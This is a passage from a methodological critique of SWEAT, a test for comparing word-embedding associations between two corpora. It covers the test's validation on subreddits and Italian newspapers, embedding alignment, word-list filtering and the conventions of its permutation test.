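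The poles were positive and negative words from the General Inquirer, a 1960s sentiment dictionary, excluding rare words and words whose use differed between the corpora. The article does not print these lists. For each pair of communities, Bianchi and colleagues trained aligned 100-dimensional embedding spaces and tested both topics, expecting a difference on one but not the other.

The table below gives their results. The gap per word is SWEAT divided by 12, and the sixth column shows the result of the conversion above. A positive value means the first community in the pair is closer to the positive pole.

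| Communities | Topic | SWEAT | Gap per word | d | As Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnarchoCapitalism, Frugal | Capitalism | 0.5661 | 0.047 | 1.31 | 1.74 | 0.0052 |
| AnarchoCapitalism, Frugal | Parenting | −0.2457 | −0.020 | −0.64 | −0.68 | 0.1479 |
| Childfree, BabyBumps | Capitalism | −0.3982 | −0.033 | −0.69 | −0.74 | 0.1196 |
| Childfree, BabyBumps | Parenting | −0.7391 | −0.062 | −1.29 | −1.69 | 0.0079 |

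Both expected differences are significant at Bianchi and colleagues' 1% level and have the expected sign. The other two are not significant even at 5%. In the plotted sums, the two significant differences are also cases of polarization, because the corpora lean in opposite directions. On capitalism, Frugal leans strongly toward the negative words and AnarchoCapitalism slightly toward the positive ones. On parenting, Childfree leans strongly negative and BabyBumps positive.

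The article's results table also marks the other two comparisons as having opposite leanings. On parenting, for example, it marks AnarchoCapitalism as negative and Frugal as positive. These marks may only restate the sign of SWEAT, since the article describes the sign of a WEAT score in the same way. They are therefore not reliable evidence that either community leans toward a pole on the unexpected topic.

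The two significant effect sizes (d) are almost equal in size, but the raw gap is 30% wider on parenting than on capitalism (0.062 against 0.047). Parenting has the slightly lower d because the scores for Childfree and BabyBumps vary more from word to word.

The unexpected differences are also far from zero. On capitalism, Childfree and BabyBumps differ by 0.033 per word, about 70% of the gap between AnarchoCapitalism and Frugal on the same words. People on Childfree may complain more in general, which would move many kinds of words nearer to the negative pole there. If the capitalism words measure this difference in tone, then tone accounts for more than half of the parenting gap, leaving about 0.028 per word for parenting itself. The capitalism list may not be a good control, because *cost* and *price* could well have different associations for expectant mothers. Still, the two topics shift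 in the same direction, and Bianchi and colleagues do not test whether parenting shifts significantly further.

The comparison between AnarchoCapitalism and Frugal is more convincing because the same objection does not apply. Their differences on capitalism and parenting have opposite signs, so a generally more pleasant vocabulary on AnarchoCapitalism cannot explain the capitalism result.

The result is less clearly about attitudes to capitalism. Several words on the capitalism list have an everyday use in a forum about saving money. *Cost* and *price* are things frugal people try to reduce, and *interest* is often what they owe on a loan. They can write negatively about all three without objecting to private ownership or free markets. SWEAT detected that the two communities use these 12 words differently, but the label "capitalism" is an interpretation that fits AnarchoCapitalism better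 than Frugal.

### Berlusconi in two Italian newspapers

The second experiment concerns Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister and media owner. Bianchi and colleagues compared the centre-left *La Repubblica* with the centre-right *Il Giornale*, which Berlusconi indirectly owned, using about 40,000 articles from March 2018 to June 2019. They chose the 12 target words by hand:

- *berlusconi*, *silvio* and *cavaliere* ("knight", his nickname)
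- *arcore*, the town where he lived
- *fininvest* and *mediaset*, his companies
- *rete4* and *tg5*, a Mediaset channel and news programme
- *fi* and *pdl*, the initials of parties he led
- *iene*, a Mediaset programme, and *vespa*, the surname of a television host

The poles came from Sentix, an Italian sentiment dictionary. After filtering, the positive pole had ten words: *meglio* (better), *bello* (beautiful), *migliore* (best), *considerato* (considered), *giusto* (right), *felice* (happy), *importante* (important), *grande* (big or great), *semplice* (simple) and *maggiore* (greater). The negative pole had eight: *morto* (dead), *peggio* (worse), *difficile* (difficult), *vecchio* (old), *impossibile* (impossible), *pericoloso* (dangerous), *male* (badly) and *purtroppo* (unfortunately).

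The SWEAT score was −0.795 (d = −1.33, p = 0.0038). On average, the target words are 0.066 closer to the positive pole in *Il Giornale* than in *La Repubblica*, as expected from the newspapers' politics and ownership. This is the largest gap in the article, and its d corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.78.

The word lists make it hard to say how much of the gap reflects opinions of Berlusconi. Only three of the 12 target words refer to him personally. The others cover his businesses, his parties and Italian television, so a newspaper that reported on Mediaset's profits would raise the score without praising him. *Iene* also means "hyenas", and *vespa* means "wasp" as well as the scooter. Bianchi and colleagues had removed an English word from the Reddit experiment because of this kind of ambiguity.

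Some of the pole words are only weakly evaluative. *Grande* and *maggiore* often describe the size of large companies and parties, and *vecchio* can simply describe the age of a politician in his eighties. The negative pole has eight words, so each contributes an eighth of the average cosine, and one such word can noticeably move every score.

The Italian experiment also lacks an unrelated topic like those in the Reddit experiment. If *Il Giornale* used more positive language about politicians or companies of every kind, the result could look the same. A second target set, such as words for a sports club or for an industry without ties to Berlusconi, would have made it possible to test this explanation.

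### How much the validation supports

All three expected differences appeared in the right direction, with effect sizes well above those for the unrelated topics. These results show that SWEAT can detect a strong contrast between communities or newspapers chosen because they disagree. They provide little information about subtler contrasts, where a statistical test would be most useful.

The evidence against false alarms is weaker because it consists of only two non-significant results. With 12 target words, a test can easily miss a real difference, so p-values of 0.12 and 0.15 do not establish that the communities agree. Two comparisons are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the test wrongly reported a difference a third of the time, it would still pass two independent checks 44% of the time.

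A Slovenian study with more controls suggests that the concern is realistic. In *Analysing Bias in Slovenian News Media*, Caporusso, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) trained word2vec vectors on news outlets with mainly left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers. They measured how close words for migrants and LGBTQIA+ people are to a vocabulary of moral disgust, and included retirees and firefighters as groups for which they expected similar results across corpora. Seven of the 18 comparisons between corpora for migrants and LGBTQIA+ people were significant at the 5% level, as were 7 of the 18 for retirees and firefighters. Many of these comparisons overlap because the study tests female, male and combined word lists for each group. Its significance test also differs from SWEAT's, using distances to 1,000 random words. Still, the results show how readily two sets of news vectors can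 differ even on words chosen as controls.

Bianchi and colleagues also supplied the expected answers themselves, from general knowledge of the communities and newspapers. Checking the results against an outside measurement would be a harder test. *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations* (2022) compares sentiment associations in vectors from individual news outlets with human ratings of the outlets' political bias, and finds a correlation above 0.7. A correlation over many outlets can show whether a measure puts them in roughly the right order, which three pairs of opposites cannot show. The same study warns that specific associations are sometimes hard to interpret.

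Product reviews also provide a known answer, because reviewers state their opinion as a star rating. *TOPol* (2025) tests a different method of comparing two corpora on 9,986 Amazon reviews, half with one or two stars and half with four or five. A similar experiment with SWEAT could use words for products as the target set. Three-star reviews could then be used to test how small a difference in opinion the statistic can detect.

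The article reports each SWEAT result as a single value, with no interval to show how much it would change with another sample of posts. In *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) compared subreddits about gender using an indicator that combines each adjective's gender association with its frequency and how often it appears in toxic sentences. To obtain a confidence interval for each subreddit, they drew 100,000 comments at random, computed the indicator, and repeated the procedure ten times. The same resampling on Childfree and BabyBumps would show whether the 0.033 gap on capitalism is stable across samples.

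Short word lists are a further weakness. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, criticise studies based on the WEAT for using few words, lacking neutral words as controls, and treating averages as if they were raw data. All three criticisms apply to the Italian experiment. Its 12 target words and 18 pole words give 216 cosines per newspaper, but SWEAT averages these into 12 scores before calculating d. The effect size is the same whether the cosines averaged into each score are similar or vary widely, so it cannot be used to tell whether the whole positive pole or only two or three of its words produced the gap.

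Bianchi and colleagues warn that a set of target words with no common meaning can also be significantly polarized, and they advise against using SWEAT to search a collection of texts for differences without a prior hypothesis. A researcher who tried many word sets and reported only the significant ones would easily find "topics" on which two corpora differ.

No other group appears to have published a re-test of SWEAT since 2021. Later researchers with similar questions have tended to build their own measures, as Caporusso and Ghafouri did with their colleagues. In *POLAR*, Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) study individuals instead of communities. They learn a vector for each author and apply the single-category formula for one word to that vector. The most direct check of SWEAT would require no new data. One could split the posts of one subreddit at random into two halves, train an embedding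 space on each, and repeat this many times to see how often SWEAT gives a significant result when there is no real difference.

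## Preparing the two embedding spaces and the word lists

Word2vec starts from random vectors, so training it twice, even on the same text, gives two embedding spaces with unrelated coordinates. Di Carlo, Bianchi and Palmonari (2019), in *Training Temporal Word Embeddings with a Compass*, compare this to two cartographers mapping Italy without a compass, whose maps would look similar except that one would be turned by an unknown angle. Alignment gives the two spaces the same orientation. The most common way of aligning them has no effect on the SWEAT score, although Bianchi and colleagues describe alignment as important for SWEAT because it keeps the spaces comparable.

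### Rotating one space onto the other

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, aligned vectors from successive decades with a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the vectors of the same word in the two corpora. The method finds the matrix Q that minimises

sum of |Qxᵢ − yᵢ|² over the matched words, subject to QᵀQ = I

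The condition QᵀQ = I allows Q to rotate or reflect the space but not to stretch it. The products yᵢxᵢᵀ add up to a single matrix, which singular value decomposition factors into USVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and S only stretches. Leaving out S gives the exact solution, Q = UVᵀ.

Both spaces must have the same number of dimensions. The researcher must also choose which words to match. Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectograms*, matched all 5,738 words in the shared vocabulary of two political subreddits because they did not want to assume which words the communities use alike. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala texts from six centuries, uses only 210 anchor words.

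### Why a rotation cannot change a SWEAT score

Every cosine in SWEAT compares two vectors from the same space, and a rotation turns both of them together. For a target word w and a pole word a:

(Qw) · (Qa) = wᵀQᵀQa = wᵀa = w · a

Setting a = w shows that lengths also stay the same, |Qw| = |w|. The numerator and the denominator of the cosine are therefore both unchanged:

cos(Qw, Qa) = cos(w, a)

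It follows that the association scores, SWEAT, its effect size and its p-value are identical with and without the rotation.

For example, the vectors w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), whose cosine is still 0.6. But the cosine between the old and new vectors for w is 0, as if the word's meaning had changed completely. Comparing a word's vector in one space with its vector in the other therefore requires aligning the spaces. SWEAT never makes this comparison, so it doesn't need alignment.

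Bianchi, Di Carlo and colleagues (2020) noted in *Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora* that tests based on word sets need no alignment, because they compare scores and not vectors. Betti and colleagues computed SWEAT on separately trained, unaligned vectors, and the lack of alignment does not weaken their results. Aligning the spaces by rotation would not have removed real differences between them, such as poles that are further apart in one corpus than in the other.

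The proof covers only rotations and reflections. Enggaard and colleagues show that an unrestricted linear map, which may also stretch the space, distorts the similarities between words within it. Mean-centring, which subtracts the average vector from every word vector, changes these similarities too. For example, the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine of 0.88, but if the average vector is (4, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Researchers often centre the vectors before a rotation because, as *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (2019) explains, two spaces can only match under a rotation if their average vectors have the same length. A researcher can use the centred vectors to find the rotation and still compute SWEAT on the original ones.

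### Training both corpora against a compass

The SWEAT experiments used a different kind of alignment, Temporal Word Embeddings with a Compass (TWEC), which Di Carlo and colleagues developed for comparing periods of time. It relies on a feature of word2vec that most users ignore. The algorithm predicts each word from the words around it, and it learns two vectors per word, an input vector for when the word is a neighbour and an output vector for when it is the word to predict. TWEC trains three times:

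1. It trains on both corpora combined and keeps the output vectors, which serve as the compass.
2. It trains on corpus 1 alone with the output vectors frozen, so that only the input vectors change.
3. It trains on corpus 2 alone with the same frozen output vectors.

The input vectors from steps 2 and 3 form the two embedding spaces. Whenever *obama* occurs near *president* in a corpus, training moves the input vector for *obama* toward the output vector for *president*. That output vector is the same for both corpora, so the two sets of input vectors share a coordinate system.

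TWEC assumes that most words mean much the same in both corpora, and that even a word whose use has shifted appears near words whose meanings are stable. *Clinton*, for instance, came to occur near *president* and *administration*, whose meanings had not changed. The method fails if the corpora have little vocabulary in common. It is still used, for example in *Metaphors' journeys across time and genre* (2026), which applies it to four sets of texts divided by century and by genre.

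Unlike a rotation, compass training changes the cosines within each space, and it may make the corpora look more alike than they are. Bianchi, Di Carlo and colleagues tested this on *New York Times* articles with analogies between years, such as *reagan* in 1987 and *clinton* in 1997. When the correct answer was a different word, the compass vectors returned the original word 37% of the time, compared with 18% for vectors trained separately and then aligned with a linear map. They concluded that the compass places a word's vectors from different periods too close together. If the same happens to target words, SWEAT will understate the difference between two communities.

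In steps 2 and 3, the input vectors can start at random or from the vectors learned on the combined corpora. The second option is more conservative, because trained vectors are harder to change. Random starts let each corpus determine its own vectors, but the results can be poor when a corpus is small. The SWEAT article reports 100 dimensions, a window of five words and five passes for each stage of training, but not the starting point.

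### Filtering the pole words

SWEAT assumes that the pole words mean the same in both corpora. If *sick* is an insult in one community and a compliment in the other, a change in a target word's similarity to *sick* reveals nothing about attitudes to the target. Aligned spaces make it possible to look for such words. Bianchi and colleagues start from a sentiment dictionary and put each word through three checks:

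1. Take the word's vector from space 1 and find the nearest word vector in space 2. Keep the word only if the nearest vector is its own.
2. Do the same from space 2 to space 1.
3. Keep the word only if its Zipf frequency is above 5.

The first two checks can disagree. For example, *awful* in corpus 1 may be nearest to *awful* in corpus 2, while *awful* in corpus 2 is closer to *terrible* in corpus 1. The Zipf scale is the base-10 logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words, so a score of 5 means 100 occurrences per million. The article does not specify whether a word must reach this score in each corpus or on average. Requiring it in each is safer because one poor vector can distort the comparison.

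The nearest-neighbour rule detects real differences in use. Bianchi, Di Carlo and colleagues trained compass vectors on about 18,000 articles from *The Guardian* and 14,500 from *The New York Times*. The British *flat* was nearest to the American *apartment*, and *biscuits* to *cookies*. But the rule can reject words whose use has not changed. *Garbage* in *The Guardian* was nearest to *bins* in *The New York Times*, with *garbage* second, so it would fail the filter. Bianchi, Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to small changes and suggest looking at several neighbours instead of one.

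The frequency threshold also makes the neighbour checks more reliable, because rare words fail them more often. The same study tested whether the vector for a British spelling, such as *labelling*, had the American spelling among its five nearest neighbours in the other newspaper. It did for 60% of pairs whose words occurred at least 20 times, and for 81% of pairs whose words occurred at least 50 times.

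A word can also pass the filter despite a substantial change in use. Enggaard and colleagues paired about 11% of the words in one corpus and swapped the words in each pair in a varying share of their occurrences. They applied the same two-way neighbour test as SWEAT's filter. Whether a word failed depended largely on whether they had swapped it more than half the time. So a pole word that one community uses in a different sense a third of the time would probably pass.

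The filter is suitable for pole words but not for target words. Enggaard and colleagues found that *republican* in one partisan subreddit corresponds roughly to *democrat* in the other. Because the communities write about Republicans so differently, the filter would remove *republican*, the most important target word for comparing their attitudes toward Republicans.

*Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) proposes comparing a word's nearest neighbours in each space, which does not require aligning the spaces. A pole word with mostly the same neighbours in both corpora is probably stable. Betti and colleagues filtered only by frequency, requiring just five occurrences in each corpus.

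### Words with more than one meaning

An ambiguous pole word can create a difference between corpora by itself. Bianchi and colleagues removed *fine* by hand from both the pole words and the target words. Its vector mixes its two senses in proportion to how often the corpus uses each. Suppose one community mostly uses it to mean "good" and the other often discusses parking fines. In the second corpus, *fine* will be closer to words about money, so that community would seem to approve more of capitalism. If the word's average cosine with the capitalism words is 0.05 in the first corpus and 0.35 in the second, and the positive pole has ten words, the difference adds 0.03 to the average association score in the second corpus. The whole gap between AnarchoCapitalism and Frugal was 0.047 per word.

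The neighbour checks would flag *fine* only if the balance of its senses differed enough between the corpora. If both communities used it for penalties equally often, it would pass, and the positive pole would still partly measure talk about money. The words that fail the neighbour test in *Dialectograms* include ambiguous ones such as *turkey* (the country or the bird) and *chamber* (an echo chamber or a chamber of commerce). Both subreddits probably use both senses of each word, but in different proportions.

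The word lists still need to be read. Those that Betti and colleagues used for song lyrics include *rose* as both a woman's name and a flower, and *bomb* as both a weapon and one of the 27 unpleasant words. The cosine of *bomb* with itself is 1, which adds 1/27, or 0.037, to its average similarity to the unpleasant pole. SWEAT cancels this amount because it is the same in both corpora, but a single-category test does not. In the Italian experiment, Bianchi and colleagues restricted the poles to adjectives and verbs, yet the negative pole includes the adverb *purtroppo* ("unfortunately").

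### Matching the training settings

A SWEAT score should reflect differences between the texts, so everything else about the two spaces should be the same, including the number of dimensions. Cosines between random vectors with n dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 dimensions and 0.06 for 300. Association scores therefore tend to be more spread out in the space with fewer dimensions, even if the texts are identical.

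Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, measured how much the WEAT's results depend on the number of dimensions. They trained word2vec and a related method, fastText, on the same English Wikipedia text at seven sizes, from 20 to 1,000 dimensions. The table gives the mean WEAT score over the seven sizes, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test | word2vec | fastText |
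|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects (pleasant, unpleasant) | 1.12 (0.55) | 0.65 (0.12) |
| Instruments, weapons (pleasant, unpleasant) | 1.52 (0.23) | 0.45 (0.14) |
| European American, African American names (pleasant, unpleasant) | 0.76 (0.33) | −0.01 (0.12) |
| Young, old people's names (pleasant, unpleasant) | −0.02 (0.39) | 0.31 (0.29) |
| Male, female names (career, family) | 1.85 (0.04) | −0.49 (0.30) |
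| Mathematics, arts (male, female terms) | 1.40 (0.49) | −0.19 (0.18) |

With word2vec, the score for flowers and insects varies by about half its mean, while the score for names with career and family words barely changes. Most word2vec scores fall as the number of dimensions rises, but fastText scores show no consistent trend, so there is no simple correction for a mismatch. Rai and Awekar trained only one model for each size, so part of the spread may come from random variation between training runs. The difference between the two columns is even larger, so both corpora need the same embedding method too.

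The amount of text also affects what a comparison can detect. Hamilton and colleagues tested whether embeddings reproduce 28 known changes in meaning, such as the shift of *gay* from "cheerful" toward "homosexual", by tracking cosines between pairs of words within each decade. Word2vec vectors trained on 850 billion words of Google Books showed the right direction of change in every case, and 89% of the changes were significant. With a cleaner collection of 410 million words, the figures were 87.5% and 50%. In the lyrics study, the male artists' corpus had 171,324 songs and the female artists' had 72,822. Drawing a random sample from the larger corpus would equalise the amount of text.

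Matching the number of passes is not enough if the corpora differ in size, because each pass over the larger corpus adjusts the vectors more often. The window size also has to match, since a wide window groups words by topic and a narrow one groups them by grammatical role. Cleaning is easy to overlook, but a message that a bot posts thousands of times could draw its words together in one corpus only. Enggaard and colleagues removed 28,449 repetitive comments from one subreddit and 69,231 from the other, many of them by bots.

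Models trained with identical settings can still give different results. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared word2vec models that differed only in their random starting point. The WEAT's gender associations were stable, but whether an association with race was significant often depended on the starting point. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) found fastText the most stable of three methods and word2vec the least.

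### How much depends on the words chosen

Changing a single pair of pole words can reverse a result. In an example from *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), *door* is more male than *curtain* if the poles are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female if they are *man* and *woman*. Longer lists reduce this problem but do not remove it. The single-category score for the African American names changed sign between two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

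*Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* (Gray, Milanova and Wu, 2024) proposed SD-WEAT, a version of the WEAT that draws the attribute words at random. SD-WEAT pools both attribute sets, draws two new sets of two words each, and computes the WEAT's effect size. It repeats this for 100 draws and reports the standard deviation of the effect sizes. Their average is close to zero because pleasant words are as likely to land in one set as in the other. A large standard deviation means the result depends strongly on which attribute words are in which set.

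The ordinary WEAT scores European American and African American names at 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the attribute lists. SD-WEAT gave 0.96 and 0.98 for the same names, so it was less sensitive to the choice of list. As a control, Gray and colleagues also drew attribute words from the whole GloVe vocabulary. For science against the arts, drawing from male and female terms gave a standard deviation of 0.78, not significantly higher than with arbitrary words (p = 0.28). Effect sizes of 0.7 or 0.8 in either direction are therefore common when two-word poles have no particular meaning.

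SD-WEAT cannot replace the poles in SWEAT, because a standard deviation has no sign and does not show which pole a target set is closer to. An SD-WEAT score can also be significant where no association should exist. In *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, Gray and Wu (2025) built a control test from diseases specific to one sex and terms for ethnic groups. The language model BERT had a significant SD-WEAT score of 0.70 on this test, although ordinary WEATs on each pair of ethnic groups were not significant.

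Another experiment in the same study is more useful for choosing pole words. Gray and Wu mixed 16 neutral words, such as *rock* and *bicycle*, into the lists of male and female terms, ran 500 tests with random draws, and averaged the effect sizes for each word. In BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical text, *woman*, *she* and *her* had the strongest associations with conditions that mainly affect women. For conditions about equally common in both sexes, the gender terms did not stand out, but *book* did. A pole word that contributes no more than a neutral word such as *rock* probably doesn't measure what the researcher intended.

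A researcher could adapt resampling to SWEAT by repeatedly drawing half of the positive words and half of the negative words, or by leaving out one word at a time, and recomputing the score each time. In the Italian experiment, if the average cosine between the Berlusconi words and *vecchio* ("old"), one of the eight negative words, differed by 0.2 between the newspapers, that word alone would account for 0.025 of the 0.066 gap.

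The target words need the same check. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reanalysed several WEAT word lists with a statistical model of the individual cosines. They found that lists of the usual length rarely give strong evidence of systematic bias, and that results vary widely between target words. Some target words were closer to the attributes that the stereotype does not associate with them.

### What a study should report

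Published comparisons of two communities have used quite different settings:

| | Bianchi and colleagues (SWEAT) | Betti and colleagues | Enggaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | word2vec | word2vec | GloVe |
| Dimensions | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Window | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Passes | 5 combined, 5 per corpus | 40 | 30 |
| Minimum frequency | Zipf above 5 (pole words) | 5 occurrences | 100 occurrences in each corpus |
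| Alignment | Compass | None | Rotation |

Betti and colleagues print all their word lists, which is what made it possible to notice *rose* and *bomb*. Even so, they do not state which of word2vec's two training methods they used. To let others repeat and check a SWEAT result, a study should report:

- the number of words in each corpus after cleaning, and the cleaning rules
- the embedding method and its version, the dimensions, window, number of passes and minimum frequency
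- the alignment method, the words it matched or the starting vectors it used, and any centring of the vectors behind the scores
- every target and pole word with its frequency in each corpus, as well as the words removed and the reason for removing them
- the mean and variance of the score over several training runs with different random starting points
- the range of scores when individual target or pole words are left out

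## What the significance tests shuffle and what they leave out

A permutation test measures how often random shuffling produces a result at least as large as the observed one, so its p-value accounts only for the variation that the shuffling simulates. The single-category test shuffles attribute words, and SWEAT shuffles the target words' scores between the two corpora. Neither p-value reflects how much the result would change with other texts, other authors or another training run.

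### Two tests with different samples

In the single-category test, the attribute words are the sample, and the null hypothesis is that their labels make no difference. The test keeps the target words fixed, so a significant result provides no evidence about other words for the same topic.

In SWEAT, the sample consists of the target words' association scores. Bianchi and colleagues model the significance test, like the effect size, on the WEAT's. For one target set in two corpora, that means pooling the 2|W| scores and dividing them into two equal sets, U and V, in every possible way:

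p = share of divisions (U, V) for which [sum of the scores in U − sum of the scores in V] is at least as large as the real SWEAT

The null hypothesis is that a word's score does not depend on the corpus it comes from. This test keeps the pole words fixed because each score is already an average over them.

Either test can therefore be significant without the other. In the worked example for SWEAT, the four target words have a mean association score of 0.04 in corpus 1 and 0 in corpus 2. Suppose their averaged cosines with the eight attribute words in corpus 1 are those from the single-category example, where the gap was also 0.04. The single-category p-value is then 0.057 in corpus 1, and it would be far higher in corpus 2, where there is no gap. SWEAT's p-value is 0.043, because the four words' scores differ consistently between the corpora, even though the cosines for pleasant and unpleasant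 words overlap too much in either corpus to show a significant lean. The reverse could happen with a target set such as flowers, if it leaned equally strongly toward the pleasant words in both corpora and so gave a SWEAT of zero.

Lengthening a word list helps only the test that shuffles that list. The single-category test shuffles the pole words, so going from eight to 25 words per pole lowers the effect size required for significance. SWEAT shuffles the target words, so the number of possible divisions increases only when target words are added.

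### SWEAT's test on four words

In descending order, the eight scores in the worked example are 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02. They add up to 0.16, and the four from corpus 1 also add up to 0.16. There are 70 ways to choose four scores out of eight, and three of them reach that sum:

- 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, which add up to 0.17
- 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and the 0.01 from corpus 1, which is the real division
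- 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and the 0.01 from corpus 2

This gives p = 3/70 = 0.043. The WEAT formula as printed counts only divisions with a strictly higher result, which leaves 1 out of 70, or 0.014. A two-sided test also counts the three mirror images, which gives 6 out of 70, or 0.086. With so few words, the p-value for the same data can fall on either side of the 5% threshold, depending on a convention that many articles do not state.

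Twelve target words allow 2,704,156 divisions, so ties matter much less. With a random sample of divisions, the number of shuffles also limits how small p can be. Bento and colleagues draw 2,000 shuffles for each author they study, then add 1 to both the number of extreme shuffles and the total. This counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, so p can never be zero, and its smallest possible value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

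### Swapping the labels within each word

SWEAT's pool contains two scores for every target word, one from each corpus, but the split into U and V doesn't account for this pairing. Both scores for *baby* can end up in the same set, as if they belonged to different words. A paired test only swaps the corpus labels within each word's pair of scores. Its null hypothesis is that, for each word, either score could equally well have come from either corpus.

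In the example, the differences between the corpora are 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.03. Swapping a word's labels reverses the sign of its difference, so four words give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of signs. Only the observed combination adds up to 0.16, so p = 1/16 = 0.0625. With four words, p cannot be smaller than this, however large and consistent the differences are.

| Target words | Unpaired divisions | Smallest one-sided p | Paired swaps | Smallest one-sided p |
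|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 64 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 | 256 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 0.0000004 | 4,096 | 0.0002 |

A two-sided test doubles these minimums. A paired, two-sided test at the 1% level therefore needs at least eight target words.

With enough words, pairing usually makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the scores of 12 words have a standard deviation of 0.06 in each corpus, and every word scores exactly 0.02 higher in corpus 1. The unpaired test compares the 0.02 gap with the spread among the words and gives a p-value of about 0.2. The paired test compares each word only with itself and gives a p-value of 1/4,096. This situation should be common, because words that are relatively pleasant in one corpus tend to be relatively pleasant in the other. When it occurs, the unpaired test will miss real differences.

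The paired test also depends on how the scores are paired. If the scores in corpus 2 were in the reverse order, the differences would be 0.08, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.00. Reversing the sign of 0.00 changes nothing, so 2 of the 16 sign combinations would reach a sum of 0.16, and p would be 0.125. The unpaired p-value would still be 0.043.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) shows how to check the false-alarm rate of a paired test. The study compares language models under two conditions and swaps the conditions' results within each test item 4,000 times. Of 180 simulated comparisons with no real difference, 12 (6.7%) were significant at the 5% level, which is within sampling error. The check covers only conditions with the same overall accuracy. A similar simulation for SWEAT would have to include pairs of corpora that differ in general tone.

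### Negative scores and the direction of the test

As with the single-category test, the one-sided formula that Bianchi and colleagues give for the WEAT produces a p-value near 1 when the score is strongly negative. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies the WEAT to many languages, therefore treats a result with a negative effect size and a p-value above 0.95 as one that becomes significant when the two target sets are swapped. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) uses p as a scale from 0 to 1, where the two ends mean perfect separation in opposite directions and 0.5 means no separation.

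The SWEAT article, however, reports p-values of 0.0079 and 0.0038 for two strongly negative scores, so it must use another convention. Either the test was two-sided, or the corpora were swapped whenever the score was negative.

The p-values reported for the non-significant results suggest that the test is two-sided. The comparison of AnarchoCapitalism and Frugal on parenting has an effect size of −0.64 with 12 target words, and its reported p-value is 0.148. A t-distribution approximation gives a p-value of 0.06 or 0.07 for a one-sided test and between 0.12 and 0.15 for a two-sided test.

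By the same approximation, the effect size of 1.31 for capitalism should have a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005 if d divides by the standard deviation of all 24 scores, as the WEAT's does. That is a tenth of the reported 0.0052. Dividing by the spread within each corpus would give about 0.005, and the other four results also fit this denominator better. If the software calculates d this way, the published values are already on the scale of Cohen's d, and the conversion in the earlier table overstates them. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results should check both the direction of the test and the denominator in the released code.

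### Why tests on words can overstate the evidence

The target words' scores are not independent, because they all use the same pole words. Suppose the positive pole has ten words, and one of them has a second meaning in corpus 1 that raises its cosine with every target word by 0.2. Each target word's association score in corpus 1 then rises by 0.02. If nothing else differs between the corpora, all 12 target words shift in the same direction and the paired test gives p = 0.0002, because it counts the effect of one pole word as 12 independent differences.

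Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use simulations to support their objection to treating averages as raw data. Even when they generated the data from a model with no bias, they easily obtained results similar to the published ones. They instead model the individual cosines with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives estimates for both single words and whole lists, with fairly wide intervals. Such a model for the Italian newspapers could use all 432 cosines and include a separate effect for each pole word, so that one unusual word would not count 12 times. It would still treat the two embedding spaces as fixed.

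Shuffling can also produce false alarms when the groups differ in something other than the property being tested. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026) compares how varied the contexts of two words are, using a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. Two words can have equally varied contexts while their vectors point in different directions on average. Shuffling then mixes the two directions, which makes the shuffled groups look more varied than either real group. Removing the difference in direction before shuffling reduced the false-alarm rate by 32.5%.

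A difference in general tone between the corpora can have a similar effect on SWEAT, because the scores are then not interchangeable even if the target words do not stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis but does not show why it is false.

### A test with random words

Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine*, developed another way to compare associations between corpora. They studied Slovenian news from two periods, 2015–16 and 2022–23, and measured how close words for migrants are to words for moral disgust and for vermin. They average the vectors in each word list into a single vector, and their significance test has four steps:

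1. Draw 1,000 random words from the vocabulary that the two corpora share.
2. In each corpus, calculate every random word's cosine with the migrant vector and with the disgust vector.
3. Subtract the second cosine from the first, which gives 1,000 differences per corpus.
4. Compare the two sets of differences with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap (k) between their cumulative distributions.

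The result can disagree with the similarity that the researchers want to compare:

| Comparison | Pole | Cosines with migrants | Change | k | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria period, Ukraine period | Disgust | −0.036, 0.033 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| Syria period, Ukraine period | Vermin | 0.064, 0.100 | 0.036 | 0.122 | < 0.001 |
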